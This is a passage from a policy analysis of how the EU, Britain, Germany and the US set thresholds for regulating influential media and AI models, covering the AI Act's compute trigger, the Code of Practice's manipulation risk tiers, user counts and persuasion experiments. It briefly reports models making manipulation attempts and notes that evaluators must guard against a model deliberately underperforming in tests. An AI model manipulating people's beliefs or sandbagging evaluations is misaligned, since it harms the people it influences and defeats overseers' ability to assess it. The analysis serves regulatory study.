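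The number of business users is also an unreliable measure of how many people a model reaches. Ten thousand dental practices might use a model to answer questions from a few million patients, while a social network could offer it to 100 million people and count as one business user.

### A popular model below the compute threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. The model is cheap to run. Two years later, 14,000 registered businesses in the EU use it in news apps, customer service and tutoring, and the company's own chat app has 30 million registered users. Designation would go as follows:

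1. The company has no duty to notify anyone, since its model has not met the capability condition.
2. The Commission opens the case on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement of the Act.
3. The Commission works through Annex XIII. The 14,000 business users create the presumption of high impact through reach, and the 30 million end-users point the same way. The model's size and training compute point the other way.
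4. If the Commission concludes that the impact is equivalent to that of a model with high-impact capabilities, it designates the model. The company then has the same legal duties as the developers of the largest models.
5. After six months the company can request a reassessment, but only for objective, detailed and new reasons, such as the loss of half its business customers. If the Commission upholds the designation, the company has to wait another six months before asking again.

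The company would probably attack the fourth step. It could argue that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and that popularity is not a capability. The Commission could reply that Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact", which would make little sense if reach could never be enough. The Commission's argument seems stronger, since Recital 111 also says that thresholds could take into account the number of users a model may affect. But the Commission has no deadline for opening a case, so a model could be popular for years before anyone examines it.

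### Too many models, and some that never qualify

The compute threshold is likely to catch a growing number of unexceptional models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, opens with a statement by the independent experts who chaired its drafting. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, with estimates suggesting hundreds within a few years. They suggested updating the threshold, giving providers a fast way to contest the presumption, and exploring thresholds based on factors other than compute, including capabilities.

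The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. A year after the chairs' warning, the consolidated text of July 2026 still contained the original number, although the Digital Omnibus on AI had amended many other parts of the Act that month.

A higher threshold would mean fewer needless reviews, but it could also leave more of the persuasive models unreviewed. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a fourteenth of the current threshold. If a developer then trains it further on transcripts of successful sales calls and political canvassing, it might become unusually persuasive, but its compute total would barely change.

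Such a model could in principle enter the class by either route, since "high-impact capabilities" might include persuasion and criterion (e) is open to any evaluation. But the Act does not require anyone to run a persuasion test on a model below the threshold, and 50,000 users would be too few to draw attention to a specialist tool. The model may therefore never enter the class, in which case its provider would not have to carry out the manipulation assessment that follows. The compute threshold identifies persuasive models only to the extent that persuasiveness rises with training compute.

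### What counts as harmful manipulation

Once a model is in this class, Article 55 of the Act requires its provider to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The Act does not prescribe a method, but one way to comply is to follow the code of practice published on 10 July 2025, whose safety and security chapter applies only to this class. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

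Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, notes that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

The code lists four "specified" systemic risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at the public on a large scale or at people whose decisions have serious consequences. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition specifically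 mentions multi-turn conversations and influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect.

This definition is broader than El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation because it includes persuasion among the means, but narrower because the influence has to be a strategic distortion. The code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, but it does not define distortion. If a model convinces two million people of something true, using sound arguments, a provider can reasonably say that the model has distorted nothing. It is less clear whether a model distorts anything when it chooses for each reader the one true fact most likely to frighten them.

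The definition covers behaviour as well as beliefs, so it includes some mobilization. A message that tricks people into joining a march would count if it targeted a large population. But a model that gives hundreds of thousands of people with the same grievance a time and place to meet does not distort their beliefs or, on any ordinary reading, their behaviour. China's phrase "social mobilisation capabilities" would cover a service that brings people together in this way.

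In March 2025, while the experts were still drafting the code, lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission's head of technology policy to object that a draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy entirely voluntary (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). The final version includes risks to democratic processes among the examples that signatories draw on when listing possible risks, but it requires them to put harmful manipulation on the list.

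### Tiers that providers set for themselves

For each of the four specified risks, signatories must define "systemic risk tiers", the levels of risk they use to decide whether a model is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Signatories can add other measures, such as the model's propensity to manipulate. For other risks, they can use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable, but they can't do this for manipulation, even though influence is much harder to measure than many technical skills.

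A provider must include a risk tier that none of its models has reached, so it always has a next threshold to watch for. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and describe the safeguards it would then need.

Each signatory, rather than the Commission, sets its own tiers. It writes them into a document called a safety and security framework, explains why they are appropriate, and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Google DeepMind's critical capability level for manipulation is an example of a threshold chosen by the developer.

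Two providers can therefore judge the same result differently. Suppose one sets its tier at a 5-point shift in opinion and the other at 15 points, and each has a model that shifts opinion by 10 points in the same experiment. The first provider's model reaches its tier and the second's does not. Even the same threshold could represent different levels of persuasion, because the code does not specify a control group. The AI Office can compare the frameworks and challenge a weak justification, but there is no common scale to settle the dispute.

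Signatories also have to apply a safety margin. It must allow for the possibility that the model improves after testing, that the testers missed part of its ability, or that someone gets round the safeguards. The code gives no formula. One simple approach would be to treat a tier as reached when

$$E + u + g \geq T$$

where $E$ is the measured persuasive effect, $u$ the statistical uncertainty, $g$ the extra effect that better prompting or later training might bring, and $T$ the tier. With a tier of 10 points, a measured effect of 7, an uncertainty of 2 and a possible gain of 2, the total is 11, so the provider would treat the tier as reached. A provider that put $g$ at zero would stay below it with a total of 9. The size of the margin can thus matter as much as the experiment.

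If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead with the model. The EU uses compute, a crude indicator, only to select models for review. Whether a model can go on sale depends partly on capability measurements, which are closer to the actual risk but much less standardised.

### How signatories must test

A provider could keep its model below a tier by testing it half-heartedly. The code therefore requires "state-of-the-art" elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's full capabilities. Testers must match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model and give it the tools and software it would have in ordinary use. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

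For manipulation, this means that if the scenario is a foreign influence campaign, testers should assume the campaign can fine-tune the model, give it information about each voter and have it talk to each voter repeatedly. They can't rely on testing a plain chatbot with a neutral instruction. Testers must also have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, since an attacker might remove the safeguards.

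Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most risks and test methods. That may be enough for a set of technical tasks, but a persuasion experiment that checks whether people still hold their new opinion a month later would need more time. The code's general wording ("appropriate" time) would cover this only if read broadly.

Outside evaluators must also test the model. They must be independent of the provider in finances and management, and have significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience evaluating models. A signatory can go ahead without them if it has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty. This exception could matter for manipulation, because the evaluators need to understand both AI models and experiments on people.

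The provider sends the results to the AI Office in a "model report", with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must update the report if there is a material change in how the model is used or in what it can do, for instance after further training or access to new tools. If the provider makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must generally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. These provisions specify when a review is out of date much more precisely than China's rules do.

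### The exemption for similar models

A signatory can avoid much of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. To qualify, the signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general capabilities and of the specific risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The signatory must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

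If the new model meets these conditions, the provider does not need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. This saves effort when a provider releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed thoroughly, and frees scarce evaluators for more important cases.

The exemption is less convincing for manipulation. A lightweight benchmark might ask a model to write persuasive messages and have software grade them. Two models could get the same grade even if only one remembers what a user said last week and speaks in a warm voice. The provider would have to recognise for itself that memory and voice could materially affect people's beliefs.

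The rules for choosing a reference model are another weakness. A model can qualify if it has been through the full assessment or if it was on the market before the code was published in July 2025. In the second case, the provider must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but need not have run a persuasion experiment on it. A provider can therefore avoid outside testing of a new model for manipulation by comparing it with an older one that nobody tested for manipulation. This is mainly a concern for smaller and cheaper models, since new flagship models usually score higher than those of mid-2025.

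### Discussions on scenarios and the start of enforcement

The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce that works on applying the code consistently. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the taskforce's third meeting covered forecasts of when models will pass a tier and realistic scenarios for harmful manipulation. The settings discussed included chatbots, third-party applications and agents.

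The choice of scenario determines how hard the testers have to try. In a chatbot scenario, they might measure how far one conversation shifts a volunteer's view. In an agent scenario, they would also have to consider a model that runs hundreds of accounts and changes its message according to the replies. The taskforce was still discussing scenarios in 2026, which suggests that signatories have no settled test on which to base their tiers.

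CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered data on how people use models after release. The AI Office discussed how such data could support monitoring and risk assessments. The data could also help evaluators check whether laboratory scenarios for manipulation resemble actual use.

Providers of these models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, the Commission says, its AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of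 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

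Incident reporting is unlikely to reveal manipulation. Under the code, a signatory has 15 days after learning that its model was involved to report a serious incident that infringes fundamental-rights law. Influence spread thinly over many voters may leave no victim who notices, unlike a hacked server, so the 15-day period may never begin.

The AI Office therefore has to find manipulation risks by reading reports and running its own tests, and it has few people to do this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

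### Two rules based on use

The AI Act also has two rules on influence that apply to AI systems (finished products), whatever the size of the model inside. Article 5 bans certain manipulative systems, and Annex III classifies systems intended to influence votes as "high-risk", which carries extra duties.

The ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

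This ban applies to small models as well as large ones. But an authority has to prove each element, including harm, and it is unclear whether a changed vote is a significant harm to the voter or to anyone else. The ban also doesn't require providers to test their systems or report to anyone in advance, so it doesn't trigger review the way the systemic-risk class does. The threat of a fine may still persuade careful companies to run tests.

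The election category comes closer to a trigger. It covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It leaves out tools whose output voters do not see directly, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics. Providers of covered systems will have to manage the systems' risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, among other duties. They will check their own compliance, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessment body.

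Coverage depends on a system's intended purpose, regardless of how many votes it changes. A chatbot sold for canvassing voters is covered, but a general assistant is not if its provider never intended it for that purpose. Because the provider writes the product description and instructions, it has considerable influence over how its system is classified. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help providers and authorities make these classifications.

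A provider can also argue that a system in the election category poses no significant risk. The provider must then document its reasons before putting the system on the market and register it in an EU database, under requirements that the Digital Omnibus has simplified. Providers cannot use this exemption if the system profiles people, which rules out most tools that tailor a message to each voter.

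The duties for this category were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will come too late for the French presidential election due in spring 2027. Systems on the market before the cut-off date need not meet the duties until their design changes significantly. The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

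Once all these rules apply, they will cover both services compared earlier. The chat service with 20 million users is likely to run on a model above the compute threshold, and the campaign tool with 50,000 users has a declared political purpose. But suppose a companion app with 300,000 users gradually draws them towards one political party, although its provider advertises only friendship. The app runs on a small model below the compute threshold, has modest reach and has no stated electoral purpose. Only the ban might apply, and only after someone has noticed the influence and can prove harm. In China, the app would have needed a security assessment before launch, but not a test of its influence.

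## Counting reach: users, sharing functions and audience shares

Reach is easier to measure than persuasion because most online services already count their users. The EU and Britain use such counts to decide which services face their strictest rules. In media law, Germany and the United States tried much earlier to measure the power of broadcasters and newspapers over opinion. All four methods have been challenged in court, so a regulator drafting a trigger for AI can see which ones held up.

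### The EU's line at 45 million users

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, applies its heaviest duties only to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Once the European Commission designates such a service as "very large", the provider must assess the risks it poses to elections, public security and fundamental rights, among other things, and submit to independent audits. According to the recitals in the text published by the Council of the EU, 45 million is equivalent to 10 percent of the EU's population, and very large services can strongly influence "the shaping of public opinion and discourse". The Commission doesn't have to show that a particular service has had such influence in order to designate it.

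The DSA counts "active recipients", a broader group than registered users. It includes people who only look at a page, traders who post listings and companies that place advertisements. On a search engine, people count only if they enter a query and see results. The provider averages the monthly figures over six months and publishes a new average at least twice a year. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), a person with a phone and a laptop should count once where possible, but the provider may not track people to find out. The provider may leave out bots if it has the technical means to identify them.

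These rules can produce quite different totals for similar services. Suppose 38 million people visit a site each month, and 10 million of them also visit on a second device without logging in. A provider that can't match the devices will count 48 million users and exceed the threshold, while one that requires users to log in will count 38 million.

### Zalando and the missing data

The online fashion shop Zalando went to court after the Commission designated it in April 2023. Zalando sells its own goods and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it an "online platform" under the DSA. More than 83 million people a month used the site, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million counted. Zalando calculated the lower figure from the value of the goods that the other sellers sold, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025).

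The EU's General Court rejected this method in September 2025 because a visitor can see a listing without buying anything. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the other sellers' information, so the Commission could assume that all 83 million had. A trigger for AI could use the same default, which would give providers a reason to keep good records and save the regulator from reconstructing them.

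Zalando also argued that a head count is a poor way to find dangerous platforms, and that different platforms would count differently. The court accepted the head count anyway. According to Garot's *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)*, the court saw no problem with overcounting, because designation depends only on whether the count passes a threshold, but thought undercounting would defeat the purpose of the law. That reasoning holds for a service far above the threshold, but the site with 38 million real visitors and 48 million recorded ones would get the full set of duties by mistake.

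The operator of the pornography site Stripchat is making such a complaint. The Commission ended the site's designation in May 2025, but the operator wants the court to annul it retroactively, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*. The operator argues that new user figures show the site should never have qualified. Zalando has also appealed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*.

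The Commission needs more exact user numbers to set the annual fee it charges very large services, because the fee depends on how many users each one has. According to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the Commission relied on two data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service. The court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had put this method in an annex to each decision instead of in a delegated act, a binding general rule that supplements the law. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2025) adds that the decisions remain in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, and the Commission has appealed.

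Observers disagree about how much the rulings settled. Garot reads them as allowing outside estimates and requiring a single method throughout the DSA. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, wrote that the judges had not decided whether such estimates are fair. Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, wrote that in August 2026 smaller and hybrid services still could not be sure which side of the threshold they were on. A regulator can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the counting method into the trigger from the start.

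### ChatGPT under the DSA

OpenAI publishes an EU user figure only for ChatGPT's search features. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million for October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just under the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. The published figure was 120.4 million in October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, and about 159 million in April 2026, according to Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest average, for the six months to 30 September 2026, as 185.6 million, or about four in ten people in the EU.

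The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By then, about fifteen months will have passed since the first published figure above the 45 million threshold. Until the designation, the Commission was still working out whether a chatbot that sometimes searches the web belongs in the class. The counting did not cause the delay, since OpenAI's own figure was far above the threshold.

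It remains unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only some of ChatGPT's EU users use search, because the chat interface doesn't necessarily search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. The Zalando default may not bring users who don't search into the count, because OpenAI can probably tell which answers drew on a web search. If the chat function doesn't qualify as a related system, a long political conversation that uses no search might be left out of both the user count and the risk assessment.

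### Britain's combination of users and functions

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 combines user numbers with functions. Ofcom, the regulator, keeps a public list of the services with extra duties. According to Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, a service on which users see each other's content enters the top class, Category 1, in either of two ways:

- it has more than 34 million average monthly users in the UK and a content recommender system, which chooses what to show each user;
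- it has more than 7 million such users, a recommender system and a function for forwarding or sharing other users' content.

Eleven services were in Category 1 in July 2026, including Facebook, TikTok, WhatsApp, YouTube and X, but also Quora and Roblox. It makes sense to lower the user threshold for services with a forwarding function, because forwarded posts can reach people well beyond the author's followers. China's 2018 regulations cover similar functions but set no user threshold.

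In effect, the British rule treats a forwarding function as equivalent to 27 million extra users. Ofcom based its recommendation on research that included a public call for evidence. The government asked for more information about the user numbers and the functions, and Dawes (2024), Ofcom's chief executive, replied in April. SCL's *Ofcom calls for evidence on additional duties for “categorised” online services* describes 7 million as around 10 percent of the UK population, and 34 million is about half. Round shares like these are easy to explain, but posts don't suddenly spread faster when a service reaches 7 million users.

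To apply the thresholds, Ofcom used its legal powers to demand user numbers and details of functions from providers, and combined the answers with its own research and third-party data. It sent out provisional decisions in March 2026 and heard the providers' comments before finalising the register.

The law required the government to base Category 1 on how easily, quickly and widely content spreads. Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) explain that a small service therefore stays off the register however risky it is, but must still meet the Act's general duties on illegal content. According to Parallel Parliament (2024), the minister who adopted Ofcom's advice in December 2024 acknowledged critics who think the risk of harm matters more than size.

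A test of spread can also catch services that have little to do with public opinion. A request reproduced in Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) describes a ministerial meeting in July 2024 about possible "outliers" in Category 1, such as Google Maps and eBay. Neither is in Category 1 today.

The Wikimedia Foundation feared that Wikipedia would be another outlier, and challenged the regulations in court. According to the legal blog ObiterJ (2025), it worried about duties it could not reasonably manage, such as giving adults tools to avoid certain kinds of legal content. One of its four arguments was that the government had misjudged how the number of users relates to the spread of content, as Digital Policy Alert's *High Court rejected Wikimedia Foundation’s challenge to classification as “category 1 service”* explains.

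The High Court rejected all four arguments in August 2025. But the judge warned that the ruling was not a "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia's operations, as quoted in MLex's *Wikipedia loses UK categorization challenge to Online Safety Act* (2025). LexisNexis' *High Court rejects Wikimedia’s pre-emptive challenge to OSA 2023 Category 1 thresholds* (2025) reports that the court also flagged a possible conflict with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression.

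In July 2026 Ofcom told the Wikimedia Foundation that Wikipedia was not in Category 1, according to PPC Land's *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 status but stays on Ofcom watch list*. The watch list covers services with at least three-quarters of the users required for Category 1. It places little burden on providers because it carries no extra duties, and it gives the regulator early warning, which would be useful in overseeing AI services that can triple their audience in six months.

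Ofcom has placed ChatGPT's search function in Category 2A, which covers search engines with more than 7 million UK users, but says this does not determine the regulatory status of the rest of the chatbot. Category 1 is poorly suited to chatbots because it counts only users of the part of a service where people can see each other's content. A chatbot could therefore advise 40 million people in private without falling into Category 1.

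### Germany's audience-share test

The number of users doesn't show what else those people read or watch. From 1997 the broadcasting treaty between the German states dealt with this by using a company's share of television viewing to decide whether it had "dominant power over opinion" (*vorherrschende Meinungsmacht*). In the version that applied in 2006, a company was presumed to have this power if its share averaged 30 percent over a year. A share of 25 percent was enough if the company also dominated a related media market, or if its television and other media together gave it as much influence as a 30 percent share would. Companies could deduct up to five percentage points for carrying regional programmes and giving airtime to independent producers.

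In 2005 Axel Springer, the publisher of the tabloid *Bild*, tried to buy ProSiebenSat.1, a television group with about 22 percent of the audience. KEK, the commission that applied the test, therefore had to compare newspapers with television. It considered how widely each medium reached people, how topical it was, and how strongly its combination of words, pictures and sound could affect them, and so gave daily newspapers two-thirds of the weight of television.

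Springer had about 26 percent of the newspaper market, which KEK converted into about 17 points. Magazines and websites, which had weights of their own, added about 3 more:

$$22 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 26 + 3 \approx 42$$

KEK concluded that the combined company would have as much influence as a broadcaster with 42 percent of the television audience, and opposed the purchase in January 2006. The competition authority also opposed it, and Springer soon dropped the bid but continued its legal challenge. In January 2014 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that the refusal under media law was unlawful.

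KEK chose the two-thirds weight by reasoning about the nature of each medium, without measuring how newspapers and television affect opinions. The exact weight made little difference, because even one-fifth would have brought the total to 30 percent. The main problem was that ProSiebenSat.1's television share was below both of the treaty's figures, so KEK's case depended on converting newspaper readership into an equivalent television share. The treaty allowed an overall assessment but gave no conversion rate. Springer won its challenge eight years after KEK's decision, too late to buy the company.

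German media authorities have since run regular surveys asking people which media matter most to them for information, and have used the answers as weights. This makes it clear where the weights come from, but people may not know what changed their minds.

### The US Diversity Index

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had already tried to take its weights from a survey. In 2003 it was relaxing its limits on owning newspapers, radio stations and television stations in the same area. It built a "Diversity Index" to find the kinds of market where mergers would do the most harm. The survey asked people where they got local news, and produced these weights:

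| Medium | Weight in the index |
|---|---|
| Television | 33.8% |
| Radio | 24.9% |
| Daily newspapers | 20.2% |
| Internet | 12.5% |
| Weekly newspapers | 8.6% |

The FCC then divided each medium's weight equally among its outlets, added up each owner's outlets and summed the squares:

$$D = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is owner $i$'s percentage share. Squaring the shares makes the index rise sharply when a few owners control most of the market.

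The equal division was the weakest step. In a city with ten television stations, each got 3.38 percent no matter how many people watched it. If the FCC had used audience figures, a station with half of all viewers would have had 16.9 percent and added about 286 points to the index instead of 11.

In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court sent the ownership limits based on the index back to the FCC. In New York, the index gave a community college's television station more weight than the New York Times Company's newspaper and radio station combined, and the court wrote that accepting this result would require it "to abandon both logic and reality". The court also thought that the index gave the internet too much weight, since people who read local news online mostly did so on the websites of newspapers and television stations. The FCC had also applied the index inconsistently,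 allowing some kinds of merger that raised the index more than others that it banned.

The court thus objected less to weighting media by survey than to the steps for which the FCC had no good evidence. A formula has the virtue of showing every weight, but that also lets a court check each one against the agency's own data. The British regulations contain a weight too, since they treat a forwarding function as worth 27 million users, but they express it as two separate conditions, and they survived a legal challenge. A regulator that can't justify how it weighs different kinds of influence against each other would do better to set a separate threshold for each and admit that the numbers are conventions.

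An AI trigger that added up chatbot conversations and social media posts would need a rule for how many posts equal an hour of conversation, and nobody has the evidence to set one. It would also repeat the FCC's problem with the internet, because an assistant that summarises newspaper articles may be a new influence on opinion or just another way to read the newspapers. Which it is depends largely on how it selects and rewords the articles.

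### Audiences that AI providers can't count

All these measures work only if somebody can observe the audience. The developer of an AI model often can't, because other companies build the model into products under their own names. The EU's count of business users in Annex XIII is only a rough substitute for measuring that audience.

Adding up the users of each product doesn't solve the problem either, because the same person may use several. If $n_i$ is the number of users of product $i$, the total reach $R$ lies somewhere in the range

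$$\max_i n_i \leq R \leq \sum_i n_i$$

A model used in three apps with 4, 3 and 2 million users reaches between 4 and 9 million people, depending on how many people use more than one of them. To find the exact number, the companies would have to match their users with each other's, which is far more intrusive than the tracking that the DSA already rules out within a single service.

A survey could estimate the total without tracking anyone. If 10 percent of 2,000 randomly chosen people had used a product built on the model, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. In the EU, that would mean 45 million people, give or take 6 million, which is precise enough to identify models far above a threshold but not to settle close cases. Respondents would need to name the model inside each product they had used, or at least name the product so that the regulator could look up the model.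 China's requirement to display the name of the underlying model would help.

Users are even harder to count for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer may know the number of downloads, but one download can supply an app with millions of users, while a thousand others may come from automated software tests. A regulator can ask large services which model they use, but it has no comparable way to count private copies. A trigger for open-weight models therefore has to rely mainly on the model's capabilities, assessed before release.

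User counts can also miss people reached by automated accounts. The DSA lets providers leave bots out of their user counts, which is sensible when bots are part of the audience, but bots can post content too. Five thousand accounts run by AI, each with 300 human followers, could reach up to 1.5 million people without adding anyone to the AI provider's user count. The DSA mentions bots and fake accounts among the risks that very large services should assess, but this assessment begins only after a service has passed the threshold.

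A single human user can spread an AI system's output to a large audience. Suppose a writing assistant has 100,000 users. All but ten use it for private letters that one person reads, while the ten post its text to separate audiences of 500,000 each. The assistant's output then reaches about 5.1 million readers, 98 percent of them through ten accounts. A trigger set at 1 million users would not cover the assistant, because it has only a tenth that many.

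The AI provider usually can't see those readers, and the social network that can see them may not know which posts came from the assistant. A regulator could borrow the British method and set a lower user threshold for AI services that can publish directly to social media or send messages in bulk. But users can still copy and paste the text themselves, so the trigger would also need to cover tools designed or sold for mass communication, however many users they have.

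## Measuring how far a system changes opinions

A regulator who knows how many people use a system still has to find out how much it changes their minds. Researchers measure this with randomised experiments. The result depends heavily on the control group, the topic, the instructions given to the model and how long researchers wait before asking participants for their opinions a final time. If the legal trigger doesn't specify these, each provider can choose the experiment that suits it.

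### A persuasion experiment, step by step

Suppose a regulator wants to know how well a chatbot can argue for a charge on cars entering a city centre. The experiment would run as follows:

1. Researchers recruit volunteers, usually through a paid survey platform.
2. Every volunteer rates the charge from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour).
3. Software assigns each volunteer at random to one of two groups. One group talks to the chatbot, which has instructions to argue for the charge. The control group does something else, such as chatting with an AI about holidays.
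4. Every volunteer rates the charge again.
5. The researchers compare the average final ratings of the two groups.

If the chatbot group ends at 57 and the control group at 49, the persuasive effect is 8 points. Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance at the start, and a news report about traffic that week would affect both. Without a control group, a researcher might see ratings rise from 48 to 57 and attribute all 9 points to the chatbot.

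For the first experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues chose ten British policy questions with moderate public support, because people who already rate a policy at 95 out of 100 can hardly go higher. Across their experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group. That could distort the result if people who dislike being lectured leave the chatbot group, because those who remain would be easier to persuade. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main findings held.

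In the same study, the measured effect depended heavily on the control group. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, shifted opinion by about 9 points compared with no persuasion, but only 2.9 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A 5-point threshold would cover the model under the first comparison but not the second.

A neutral conversation is probably the best standard control for a trigger. It cancels out any effect of simply chatting with an AI, and every provider can reproduce it. A comparison with a leaflet or an advertisement instead measures what the AI adds to the persuasion people already encounter.

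### How many people a test needs

People's ratings vary so much that two groups will differ a little even if the chatbot has no effect. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings (a measure of their spread) and $\delta$ is the smallest difference the test should detect. The first $z$ value is 1.96 for a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. The second is 0.84 for a power of 80 percent, which means that the test will detect a real difference of size $\delta$ four times out of five. With a standard deviation of 25 points, this becomes

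$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times 25^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{9{,}800}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 2-point difference therefore takes about 2,450 people per group, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 9,800. Researchers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for people's starting ratings, which predict much of the final rating. If the correlation between the two ratings is $r$, the required sample size is multiplied by $1 - r^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 880 people per group.

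Small samples favour the provider. With 300 people per group and no adjustment for starting ratings, a test would detect a true effect of 3 points only about three times in ten. The rest of the time, the provider could truthfully report that it had found no significant effect.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), writing for the research organisation FAR.AI in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, make a similar complaint about Google's safety report on its Gemini 3 Pro model. Google found that the model made more attempts at manipulation than earlier ones, but saw no evidence that it was better at manipulating people. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5. They consider a real increase the most likely explanation, although the error bars were too wide to rule out no increase.

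A trigger can deal with this by adding the statistical uncertainty to the measured effect, as in the safety margin for the EU's tiers. In the example with 300 people per group, the uncertainty is about 4 points, so a measured effect of 1 point would count as 5. A provider whose total passed the threshold would have to test more people or accept the review.

### What makes a model more persuasive

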